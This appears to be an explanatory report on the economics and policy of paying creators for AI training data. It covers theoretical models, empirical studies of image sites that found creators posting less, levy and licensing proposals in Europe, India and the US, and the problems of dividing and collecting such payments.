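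In a second version of the model, creators use AI to produce their work, and the developer has to offer everyone the same price. As the AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and an extra piece of it is worth almost nothing. If ordinary creators then outnumber original ones nine to one, the price can't rise above 0.1, however scarce original work becomes. Original creators with better alternatives may leave, and without them, more ordinary material can't raise the model's accuracy above a fixed limit. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". They acknowledge that it depends on the single price, since a developer that could recognise original work would keep paying for it. Developers already do this when they hire experts by specialism.

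### A single seller for many creators

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would sell on behalf of all creators. It would charge a fixed sum as well as a price per unit, because raising the price per unit is not enough. In the example with c at 0.1, a price of 1 would produce the ideal effort of 10, but the developer would then pay 10 for data worth 10 and have no reason to take part.

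The unit price stays at 1, so the creator supplies 10 units at a cost of 5. A fixed rebate to the developer then splits the remaining gain of 5. If bargaining power is equal, there are no running costs and neither side gains anything without a deal, the developer gets 2.5 back and pays 7.5 in total. The creator earns 2.5 after her costs, twice what she earned from the dominant buyer, and the developer earns the same 2.5 as before. With many creators, the intermediary would divide their share according to what each contributes, using a method related to the Shapley value, so original work would earn more.

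This works in theory because the intermediary is assumed to know each creator's costs, effort, originality and alternative income. In practice, creators would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their originality, and nobody has a reliable way to check it across millions of works. The intermediary could at first base prices on what readers pay for similar work, but if AI developers became the main customers, it would have no other market to use for comparison. A group of sellers that fixes a common price would probably also need an exemption from American antitrust law.

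### When payment replaces sales

Payment for training can also affect a creator's ordinary sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from its own AI. The model has two creators, one better than the other. Buyers' tastes differ, so a creator's picture suits some buyers better than others. Once the platform has trained its AI on both creators' work, the AI can match any taste exactly. A creator who leaves the platform takes her training data with her.

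Luo and colleagues compare two rules. Under the first, creators must allow AI training to sell on the platform, and they earn only a share of their own sales. Under the second, creators may refuse, and those who agree also split a share of the AI revenue equally. The table applies the researchers' formulas to one of the cases they plot, in which the two creators have quality of 0.7 and 0.4, the creators' revenue share is 30 percent, and the AI's quality is zero before it learns from them.

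| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | 0.351 | 0.625 |
| Price of AI pictures | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 4.9% | 0% |
| Buyers choosing the stronger creator | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Buyers choosing AI | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's net income | 0 | 0.071 |
| Stronger creator's net income | 0.028 | 0.081 |
| Platform's profit | 0.429 | 0.389 |
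| Consumer surplus | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.519 | 0.544 |

Without payment for training, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs. The platform wants her data, so it keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for her to sell some. Once a share of the AI revenue covers her costs, the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of creators' pictures by more than three quarters, and most of their buyers move to the AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

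Both creators end up with more money, although one no longer sells any pictures. The total rises because the AI suits most buyers' tastes better. Consumers lose almost all their surplus because the platform charges AI users exactly what the pictures are worth to them and now charges more for the alternative. The platform also loses in this example, but only because the law makes it pay for training. If the creators' costs were twice as high, the platform would choose to pay, since it would earn 0.389 by paying and 0.353 by not paying.

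The model gives the same result if users need moderate effort to get the picture they want from the AI, but if they need a lot of effort, the weaker creator's sales return. It also gives the same result if the weaker creator's pictures improve the AI very little, as long as the creators split the money equally. If payment instead depends on how much each creator's work improves the AI, a weaker creator whose pictures add little may not earn enough to stay.

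The result depends more on the assumption that the platform loses valuable data when one creator leaves. With only two creators, each one's data matters a great deal. On a site with a million photographers, losing one would hardly affect the AI, so the platform would already have little reason to protect anyone's sales, and paying for training would displace fewer of them. A permanent licence to pictures already on the site would weaken that protection in the same way. The model also fits a platform that sets the price of human work better than it fits a newspaper, which sets its own subscription price whatever OpenAI pays it.

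Luo and colleagues hold the quality of creators' work fixed, so the gain in the total excludes any change in what photographers produce once their income comes from training an AI instead of from people who chose their pictures.

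## Whether unpaid use reduces the supply of new work

In Luo and colleagues' model, creators make equally good pictures whatever they earn. In Peukert's model, creators make about a fifth fewer works once AI arrives and nobody pays them, and his case for a statutory licence depends on that fall. By his formulas, free use would be worth about $101.5 billion a year if creators produced as much as before, more than the $98.8 billion from a statutory licence. If their output fell by 38 percent, free use would be worth only about $63 billion.

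Creators may produce less new work because developers train on their existing work without asking or paying, or because AI-made work takes their audience. A rule requiring permission for training deals directly with the first cause. It affects the second only if it makes AI-made work worse or more expensive, since an illustrator can still lose customers to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures.

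### Evidence from image sites

Most of the evidence comes from sites where people post pictures. In 2020 Unsplash, a free stock-photo site, released 25,000 of its roughly 6 million images for commercial AI training. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with others who were eligible but left out.

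DeviantArt, a large art site, launched an image generator called DreamUp in November 2022 and put its members' work into the training data by default. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared digital artists, whose work such generators easily imitate, with people who make jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand. Lin excluded artists who used AI from both groups.

Lofter, a Chinese art site, launched its own AI art generator in March 2023, while another Chinese site, Graffiti Kingdom, banned AI art. Huang, Fu and Ghose found in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* that creators became less active on Lofter and more active on Graffiti Kingdom.

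The fourth study, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), is about a stock-image marketplace. According to the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), the marketplace announced in December 2022 that artists could sell AI-made images if they labelled them, but it kept such images out of certain markets.

| Site | Comparison and period | Change in human-made uploads | What the comparison captures |
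|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | 8,298 photographers in the release and 3,754 left out, from 18 months before to about 3 years after | Down 37–38% | Being trained on |
| DeviantArt | 4,388 digital artists and 559 craft artists, January 2021 to December 2023 | Down 21% | Being trained on and competing with AI |
| Lofter | Activity around the launch of the generator in March 2023 | Down 40–50% | Reaction to a site that embraces AI |
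| Stock-image marketplace | Markets open and closed to AI images, around the policy change of December 2022 | Down about 20% | Competing with AI |

The Lofter figure comes from Lin's account of an early version of that study, and the marketplace figure comes from Peukert. Peukert describes the four effects as similar in size and puts the fall on Unsplash at roughly 20 percent, but the Unsplash paper, which he co-wrote, reports nearly twice that. So two of the declines are about 20 percent and the other two are about 40 percent.

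Lin's estimate is also uncertain. A different statistical method gives a fall of 12 percent, which could be due to chance, and limiting the influence of unusually productive months gives 14 percent. But the true fall may have been larger, because some artists had deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data.

### Being trained on

The Unsplash study comes closest to isolating the effect of having one's work used for training, because AI-made pictures competed with both groups of photographers. The release also came two years before image generators became widely available. Photographers can't have been reacting to lost sales on the site, since Unsplash gives pictures away. They may have feared future competition or objected to the use itself.

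Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports that professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and that the overall fall in uploads grew after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Photographers in the release were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps pictures out of AI training. Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images on the site by about 4 percent.

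Digital artists on DeviantArt faced both unpaid training on their work and new competition from AI. Lin attributes the fall to training, partly because there was no sign that AI pictures had drawn viewers away from human artists. Most artists on the site had also said little about Midjourney or Stable Diffusion earlier that year, and protested only when DeviantArt put their own work into the training data.

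The site changed its default to exclude members' work after two days, but digital artists were still posting less a year later. On Lofter, the decline continued even after the site removed its generator. An opt-out may therefore do little to restore output once creators distrust a site.

### Making less or posting less

Artists who post less on DeviantArt may still be making as much art. Lin tested this on 1,467 artists who also had professional accounts on Instagram. Their DeviantArt posts fell by 24 percent relative to those of craft artists, while their Instagram posts showed no clear change. Lin concludes that they withheld work from DeviantArt but made as much as before. Pictures they posted on both sites generally got more likes and comments on Instagram than pictures they posted only on Instagram. That difference did not change significantly after DreamUp arrived, so there is no sign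 that they began to hold back their best work from DeviantArt.

The Unsplash photographers didn't post significantly more or less on Instagram. Esade takes this to mean that they hadn't simply moved there. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that they took fewer photographs. A photographer who used to post every picture on both sites and now posts some only on Instagram would also show no change in Instagram posts.

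These comparisons could still miss a modest fall in production. Lin estimates a 6 percent decline on Instagram, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 8 percent. Many artists also post old or unfinished work, so the number of posts is an imperfect measure of how many new pictures they make.

A picture posted only on Instagram may be effectively lost to a developer that trains on DeviantArt, but not to the public. Peukert's model treats the decline as a loss of new works that creators must be paid to replace. If creators are only keeping finished works off one site, getting those works back may cost much less, because nobody has to pay for making them.

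### Competing with AI

The marketplace study gives better evidence that people produce less work for sale. Goldberg and Lam found that AI images replaced human-made ones and drove out weaker creators in particular. But total sales and the variety and quality of images all rose, so buyers were better off. A fall in human work hurts the people who used to make it, but it harms the public only if AI can't supply an adequate substitute or if future AI needs the missing work.

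*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrations and comics, uploaded less after a prominent image generator launched. Comic artists' uploads changed less, because a comic needs a consistent style from panel to panel, which was hard to maintain with AI. Uploads fell most among illustrators who drew characters from franchises, such as Pokémon, for which AI users had posted large numbers of pictures. This pattern suggests that competition played a part, since anger about AI training would not obviously give Pokémon artists more reason to stop than other illustrators.

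Human illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, a measure of viewers' attention. According to Kim and Jin, heavily exposed illustrators responded partly by changing what they drew. They avoided the tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of franchises.

Other artists, about 11 percent of Lin's sample, took up AI, and those already on DeviantArt then posted 55 to 60 percent more. The total number of new pictures can therefore rise while the number made without AI falls. Whether AI-assisted pictures are as useful for training depends partly on how well developers can use synthetic data.

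Evidence on whether AI has reduced creative workers' incomes is mixed. Makridis, in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, finds little sign that exposure to AI reduced artists' earnings through 2023, though employment in the more exposed artistic occupations may have grown more slowly. Peukert cites studies of freelance websites that found less demand for translation, writing and graphic design, and lower earnings for freelancers who do this work. Freelancers sell small, separate jobs that customers can easily give to AI, so they would face competition from AI before artists with salaries or long contracts. Image generators have also improved a great deal since 2023, where Makridis's findings end.

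### Forums and news sites

Several studies cited by Peukert found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free, fell markedly after ChatGPT's release. This is probably because programmers now ask ChatGPT instead. Paying for training data would not bring them back, because the chatbot is faster. But any developer could learn from the public answers on Stack Overflow, while only OpenAI and the user have access to a conversation with ChatGPT.

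A forum can get fewer posts without getting worse. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, another theoretical paper by Gans, considers people who contribute because they want a good public resource. In the model, when AI supplies contributions like theirs, they have more reason to make contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. This is plausible for programmers who care about the site, but less so for those who answer easy questions to build a reputation.

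News publishers depend on website visits for advertising revenue and new subscribers. Google's AI Overviews, which answer a query above the search results, could reduce those visits. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that people were about half as likely to click on a result when Google showed an AI summary. But Google shows summaries mostly for certain kinds of query, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

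Peukert reports a study by Duch-Brown and colleagues (2025) that compared news sites' traffic in the United States, where Google had introduced AI Overviews, with traffic in the EU, where it had not yet. Total traffic stayed stable. When ChatGPT began adding links to its answers, news sites got more visits, but each visitor looked at fewer pages.

Both results can be right. Suppose a summary halves the clicks from each search it appears on. A newspaper that gets 30 percent of its visits from Google, with summaries on a fifth of the relevant searches, loses 3 percent of its visits, which is hard to detect. A small advice site that gets 80 percent of its visits from Google, with summaries on half of the relevant searches, loses 20 percent. An average across news outlets would not show the advice site's loss.

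Experience with Google News suggests that showing headlines and links can help publishers. When Google News closed in Spain, visits to news outlets fell by 8 to 14 percent. But the comparison with AI becomes weaker as AI answers improve, because readers who get a complete answer have less reason to click than readers who see only a headline. The traffic studies also measure visits, not the amount of reporting. A newspaper may keep the same number of reporters for years while its traffic falls, and then close.

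### What missing works cost a model

If creators do withhold work, the loss to AI depends on which works they withhold. Peukert cites Jia and Nagaraj (2025), who found that language models answer questions better about copyrighted books that were in their training data than about those that were not. A model trained without a particular novel may be unable to identify its characters. This doesn't mean that the model also writes or reasons worse. Testing that would require comparing models trained with and without a large body of books. Other books can often make up for the missing novel when a model is learning general skills, but not when it is asked about that novel.

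An opt-out can skew the training data even when few rightsholders use it, because those who do are not a random sample. According to Peukert, a small number of rightsholders, such as stock-photo sites, account for most of the use of one large opt-out registry. Losing 2 percent of all pictures at random would hardly matter to a developer, but losing the same number from a few professional photo libraries could leave a model noticeably worse at the subjects they cover.

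Requests to keep crawlers out are most common on news and finance websites, but a request does not always keep a work out of a model. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), by Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony's AI research arm, cites a study that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a public collection of images and captions. It also cites evidence that crawlers comply less with stricter restrictions. Counting opt-outs therefore overstates how much material developers have lost.

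A lot of useful text would stay online even if AI developers paid nothing for it. Governments publish reports because they have to, universities want people to read their research, and software companies need customers to understand their products. Small specialist sites that depend on advertising are more at risk, and they may hold the only good account of an unusual machine or a rare plant disease. Paying to keep material available makes most sense when the material improves models, would otherwise disappear, and belongs to someone too small to negotiate a licence.

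### Whether payment would bring work back

Artists do respond to money. Peukert cites research by Towse (1996) that found they spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. He also cites Giorcelli and Moser (2020), who found that composers wrote more and better operas in the parts of Italy that received copyright law under Napoleon. Those regions went from no protection to some, and opera was expensive commercial work.

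Extending existing protection did much less. Britain lengthened copyright in 1814 and the United States in 1998. Both extensions raised prices, and the research that Peukert reviews finds that longer terms lead to little or no additional work. This is unsurprising, since a dollar received in 70 years is worth about 3 cents today at an interest rate of 5 percent. A training fee paid this year could have a much stronger effect if the creator receives it and has to make something new to earn it, whereas a payment for old books is more like a longer copyright term.

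Lower income for creators does not always mean less new work, because the cost of making it may fall too. Lin cites research by Waldfogel that found no significant change in the quality of new recorded music after Napster, the file-sharing service, made it easy to copy songs without paying. Digital tools had also made music cheaper to record and distribute. AI is now cutting costs again, at least for creators willing to use it.

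Payment may also not be what the artists on these sites wanted. Many post pictures to gain recognition or attract commissions, and Lin suggests that they feared imitation or were frustrated that a model had taken their ideas. A few dollars a year would address neither complaint, but a dependable right to refuse training might. The popularity of Unsplash+ doesn't show which matters more to contributors, because the service offers both payment and protection from training.

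The findings for pictures may not carry over to work that takes longer or costs more to make. An illustrator can stop posting immediately, but a novelist who quits in 2026 may still have a book coming out in 2028. Films need investors, who can move their money elsewhere, and newspapers have to pay their reporters every month, so film and news producers could respond more strongly to lost income than people who draw partly for pleasure. Musicians who earn mostly from concerts might respond less. None of the studies of creators' output above covers novels, films, songs or news reporting, where copyright owners have brought many of the largest suits.

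## Proposals for collective payment and for rights in data

Payment can support new work only if it reaches the people who would do that work. Individual deals mostly pay large rightsholders, so companies, governments and scholars have proposed ways to pay creators as a group. Each proposal has to specify who pays, what the payment is based on, the rate, who receives the money, how it is divided, and whether a creator can refuse.

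### A levy, a mandatory licence and a new right

Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, called for a European levy in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) reports that companies offering AI models in Europe would pay a share of their revenue into a central fund for new content and the cultural sectors. In return, developers would get a legal right to train on anything freely accessible online. Mistral has not confirmed a rate. Tech.eu cites a report of 1 to 5 percent, while European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives about 1 to 1.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, a developer with €1 billion of European revenue would pay €15 million a year. That is a low price for legal certainty, given that Meta reportedly agreed to pay News Corp alone up to $50 million a year.

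*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European think tank Open Future, develops the idea further. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access, wherever they trained the models, so they could not avoid paying by training abroad. Rightsholders would lose their opt-out for publicly available content. The scheme would not cover paywalled material or retrieval, so a newspaper could still sell licences for both.

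Most of Open Future's fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collective management organisations, which collect royalties for many members. Authors and performers would have a guaranteed share that they could not waive, even if a publisher asked them to. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future's summary does not specify the rate, the size of the shares or how to count "deemed model access". The counting method probably matters most for companies that build their own model into another product. For example, a search engine that answers questions for free sells no access to its model, so it would pay nothing unless the law assigned it a notional amount.

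India's government has gone further than most in developing such a scheme. In December 2025 a committee under its industry department published a paper called *One Nation, One License, One Payment*. The committee rejected both free training, which large technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Under the committee's alternative, described in Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and rightsholders could not opt out. A new central body would collect a share of AI revenue and pay rightsholders who had registered their works. The Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* reports that developers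 would owe nothing until they launched a product commercially, but BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that the royalties would also cover past use.

The Indian plan has since stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but still had not published it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In July the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from training on articles by the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge provisionally found this training to be fair dealing, an Indian exception similar to fair use, and thought that developing a language model would be uneconomic if training needed licences from many sources. That is a good argument against individual licensing,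 but it supports a single mandatory licence as much as it supports free use. While the ruling stands, though, developers have less reason to accept any licence.

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training. Its holder could still refuse permission, while people would remain free to learn from the work. RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* explains that creators would have to register a work to get the right. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, expect brokers to negotiate for groups such as novelists or news publishers, with supply and demand setting the price. To enforce the right, they propose audits of training data, rewards for employees who report unlicensed use, and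 penalties well above the licence fee.

RightsTech points out that the scholars have not drafted a legal definition of machine learning or said whether a licence would cover only the training or also the model's later use. If it covered later use, an owner could let the licence expire and then demand far more than the work added to the model's value, because retraining a large model is expensive.

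| | Mistral | Open Future | India | Learnright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies offering AI models in Europe | Companies selling access to AI models in the EU | Developers with a commercial product | Developers that train on registered works |
| Base | Revenue | EU revenue from model access | AI revenue | Whatever the parties agree |
| Rate | Unconfirmed; press reports range from 1% to 5% | Not stated | Not stated | Negotiated |
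| Who receives it, and by what formula | A fund for new content and culture | Rightsholders, with a guaranteed part for authors and performers; a fixed share for libraries and similar bodies | Rightsholders who register | Registered rightsholders, through brokers |
| Can a creator refuse? | Not for freely accessible content | Only by restricting access | No, if access was lawful | Yes, after registering |

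Under the Indian scheme, a novelist who doesn't register gives up a payment, while under the learnright she also gives up the power to refuse AI training on her work. Professional publishers would register routinely, but most people who write forum posts would not. Pasquale and colleagues regard this as an advantage. According to Eastwood's *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training*, they think automatic protection would be impractical and would cover a lot of material of little value. A registration rule may conflict with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which bars countries from making foreign authors' rights depend on such formalities.

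### What a levy would pay

Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year in a country that charges a 3 percent levy. The levy raises $3 billion. If administration takes 10 percent, the remaining $2.7 billion would provide $2,700 for each of one million authors or $6.75 for each of 400 million residents.

| Levy rate | Left after administration | Each of 1 million authors | Each of 400 million residents |
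|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.9 billion | $900 | $2.25 |
| 3% | $2.7 billion | $2,700 | $6.75 |
| 5% | $4.5 billion | $4,500 | $11.25 |
| 7% | $6.3 billion | $6,300 | $15.75 |

A payment of $2,700 a year is better for an author than the single payment of $2,500 that HarperCollins offered for a book. If publishers took half, the author would get $1,350 a year. The $2,700 figure is also based on an equal split, which is unlikely. If the top 1 percent of authors received half the money, they would each get $135,000 a year and the rest would each get about $1,360.

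Residents would receive little at any of these rates. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, the levy would have to raise about $444 billion, more than four times the companies' revenue. Residents would also fund part of their own dividend through higher prices. If the companies passed on 70 percent of the levy, AI customers would pay $2.1 billion of it, or $5.25 per resident if all the customers live in the country. The average resident would then be $1.50 better off after receiving the dividend.

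The same $2.7 billion could instead pay for new work, as Mistral proposes. Peukert estimated that restoring the flow of new works would cost $2.2 billion a year. That figure is uncertain, but if it is right, a 3 percent levy would be enough. The royalty in his model took about half of developers' revenue because that revenue was under $5 billion, rather than $100 billion.

The choice of which revenue to charge can matter more than the percentage. A hypothetical developer might earn $50 billion worldwide, including $10 billion in the EU, of which $4 billion comes from selling access to models. It would pay $2.5 billion at 5 percent of worldwide revenue, $300 million at 3 percent of EU revenue, and $120 million at 3 percent of EU revenue from model access.

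### Where European reform stands

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026. It called for voluntary collective licensing and full transparency about training data, according to Wolters Kluwer. If a developer didn't comply with the transparency requirements, courts would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026) reports that Parliament also wanted a European register of the works used for training and of their owners' opt-outs.

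Parliament opposed granting a general training licence in return for a flat payment, which is roughly what Mistral asked for ten days later. But *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that Parliament also wanted a possible solution for paying rightsholders for past use. The member who drafted the resolution went further in an accompanying statement and urged a flat fee of 5 to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Parliament does not vote on such statements, so the rate is that member's own proposal.

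A resolution does not bind the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws. The Commission ran a consultation from 29 September to 3 November. It covered AI and three other subjects, including pirated broadcasts of live events, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the Commission is considering "targeted changes" to copyright law. The Commission's title for the consultation, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, leaves open whether it will propose anything.

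Open Future submitted its mechanism to this consultation. *Key Issues* (2026), by Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free copyright licences, proposes a levy for a general fund to support open information. The levy would not give any creator a right to payment.

By early December the process had not produced a bill. On 1 December Parliament's culture committee adopted recommendations for a transparent licensing market, with 21 votes in favour and three abstentions. *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* (Schlinger, 2026) quotes the committee's lead member defending artists' right to refuse AI training. A levy that abolished the opt-out would therefore face resistance in Parliament, which would have to approve it.

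### Paying everyone whose data companies use

Copyright leaves out much of what AI learns from people. A driver's route, a patient's scan and a customer's corrections to a chatbot can all improve a model, but they may contain no expression that the person owns. Several older proposals would pay for such data.

| Proposal | Who pays, and how the price is set | Who receives the money | Can a person refuse? |
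|---|---|---|---|
| Data as labour | Companies pay a rate that a data union negotiates | The people who produce the data | Yes, by withholding new data |
| Data cooperative | Companies buy access from the cooperative | Members, by rules they choose | Yes, by not joining |
| Property in personal data | Buyers pay a price agreed with each owner | The owner | Yes |
| Data dividend | Companies pay a tax or levy set by law | Every resident, usually equally | Usually not |

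In 2018, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and others argued for treating data as labour. They said that people who use online services do useful work when they produce data, and should be able to form unions and bargain over pay. Nick Vincent, who studies the bargaining power of people who supply data, likewise advises them not to negotiate alone.

A strike needs very wide support when people's data are similar. The formula V = H/(1 + aH) gives the value V of data from creators who all follow the same trend, where H is their total effort. If H is 1,000 and a is 1, the value falls by about 0.01 percent when a tenth of the people stop contributing, and by 9 percent when 99 percent stop. The company also keeps the data it already has, so a strike works best where only fresh data are useful, as with road traffic.

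Data cooperatives collect and sell their members' data on terms the members choose. The EU's 2022 Data Governance Act recognises them as a type of intermediary. A cooperative of patients with a rare disease could bargain effectively with a drug company, which can't easily find the same data elsewhere, but a cooperative of ordinary shoppers would have little bargaining power.

European privacy law lets people see, correct, delete and move their personal data, but it doesn't make them owners who can sell it outright. In 2020, Jones and Tonetti made an economic case for consumer ownership. Many companies can use the same data at once, but a company that owns data may hoard it to keep rivals out. In their model, consumers who own their data sell it widely and hold back what they consider private, which comes close to the best outcome for society.

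That result is less convincing when one person's data reveal information about another, as with the young parents' purchase histories. An owner who refuses to sell then keeps little private, and one who sells gets a low price. Ownership is also hard to assign, because a message has a sender and a recipient, and a genetic test reveals facts about relatives.

A data dividend avoids these problems by paying everyone whether or not their data mattered. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed one in 2019 without giving a rate or a formula. Supporters often compare it with the yearly dividend that Alaska has paid its residents since 1982 from an oil-funded investment fund. But Alaska owned the oil land and saved part of the income from it for years, while a levy on current AI revenue would start with no fund. A data dividend would also not give anyone an extra reason to produce useful data,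 so it has to be justified as a way to share wealth.

### Bills in the United States

The main bills in Congress would help copyright owners find out whether their work was used in training, or sue over it, and would leave the price to courts and negotiation. The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer's training records if she believes in good faith that it used her work. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The CLEAR Act would require developers, before releasing a model, to notify the US Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they had used to train it.

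Learning that a work was used for training helps its owner little if a court finds the use fair. Disclosure would matter most for pirated copies and for training that a court considers unfair. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* adds that both bills serve copyright owners, and many working authors no longer own their copyright because they have transferred it to a publisher, label or studio.

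The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted works for AI without their express consent. Each person could claim at least $1,000, so a million successful claims would cost a developer at least $1 billion. As with statutory damages for piracy, this threat could produce large settlements that bear little relation to the data's value. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

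States have less room to act, because federal law bars them from creating rights equivalent to copyright. They can still require disclosure and protect personal data. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. A California bill, AB 412, proposed requiring developers to tell copyright owners who ask whether their works were used to train a model. A background paper by California Legislature staff (2025), written for a hearing that December, also covers creators' demand for payment.

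### Whether collective licensing can work

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, doubts that collective licensing is feasible for AI training. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, accepts that a shared licence would cost less to negotiate than millions of separate ones, but still sees significant hurdles. The law professor Matthew Sag argues that the system used by ASCAP, an American society that collects royalties for songwriters, doesn't suit language models. A radio station can report how often it played a song, but there is no comparable record of which books contributed to a trained model's answer.

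Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, defend collective licensing as a way to reconcile copyright with AI. Malone and Pasquale reply to sceptics that workable payment schemes have emerged for earlier technologies. Other supporters argue that developers need licences mainly for professional work, which a manageable number of publishers and agencies control. Their argument is persuasive for books and news, but it doesn't cover most of the web.

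A compulsory levy solves the problem of owners who don't join, and it also reaches developers who would never volunteer. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* makes the point about developers in discussing a Dutch language model that uses only licensed material. The model's contracts work much like a levy, but they can't bring in the large commercial developers whose revenue would make such a system worth running.

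Both kinds of scheme need a way to divide the money. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes two common formulas. The first pays by the volume of work contributed, as the stock-photo company Shutterstock does, but this gives people a reason to submit masses of AI-made material. If a million authors each registered ten works and one person registered ten million AI-written texts, a fund that couldn't tell them apart would pay that person half of the $2.7 billion. The second pays by each work's influence on the model's outputs, but researchers disagree about how to measure that influence and how to convert it into payments. A fund could instead use book sales, library loans or audience figures, but it would then reward popularity, regardless of what the work contributed to AI.

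### Who would capture the money

A collective fund can still favour large rightsholders, who have complete records, lawyers and seats on the boards of collecting societies. India's plan would pay only registered owners, and Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises it for leaving out open information such as Wikipedia. Open Future's guaranteed share for authors is only a partial answer, because a publisher with strong bargaining power couldn't take that share directly but could offer a smaller advance to an author who expects money from the fund.

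A public fund would at least avoid an effect that Luo and colleagues found in their model of picture platforms, where paying creators for training lets the platform stop protecting their sales. This happens because creators must stay on the platform to be paid. If a creator received her levy payment wherever she sold her pictures, the platform would still have to protect enough of her sales to keep her there.

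### Payment without consent

Many creators object to any scheme that takes away their right to refuse. In the British government's consultation, 88 percent of online survey respondents wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure opinion among all creators. *Dream machine* (2026) describes consent as the simplest and most universal argument behind that response. On this view, a work belongs to its creator in a way that copyright does not fully capture, so training on it requires her agreement. Payment doesn't resolve this objection, because a songwriter may not want her songs to train a music generator at any price.

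Open Future replies that creators could still control their work by restricting access. That works better for a newspaper with subscribers than for an illustrator who needs strangers to see her pictures. She also can't restrict access to copies that clients and fans have posted. What creators would give up depends on existing law. Where courts allow training without payment, they would gain a payment and lose nothing, but in the EU they would lose a legal right to opt out. That right has been hard to use, so some might accept the exchange, though probably not those who can sell licences on their own.

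### Competition law and small developers

American antitrust law generally forbids competing sellers from agreeing on a price. Employees are exempt when they bargain through a union, but freelance writers and photographers usually aren't. RightsTech considers antitrust the harder problem for the learnright, because a single broker for all the major news publishers could charge whatever it liked. It points out that ASCAP and BMI, another American music society, spent decades under court supervision for this reason.

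Several competing brokers would avoid the legal problem but weaken the sellers. If ten newspapers with similar archives each had a different broker, competition would again push the price towards zero. Malone and Pasquale present the learnright as a market solution without government price-setting. However, creators may get a good price only if one broker represents most of a field, and a court or regulator would then probably have to limit what that broker charges. A statutory levy avoids price-fixing between sellers because a public authority sets the rate, though rightsholders and developers will both lobby over the rate.

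Small developers would usually find a percentage of revenue easier to afford than a fixed licence fee. A broker's fee of $1 million would be 10 percent of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, but 0.01 percent for a developer that earns $10 billion. Malone and Pasquale expect start-ups to pay proportionally less, but RightsTech notes that the original proposal does not discuss how it would affect start-ups or open-source developers. Takshashila's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), comments by an Indian policy institute, warns that even India's revenue-based licence could stall innovation. It prefers an opt-out for public material and commercial licences for private datasets.

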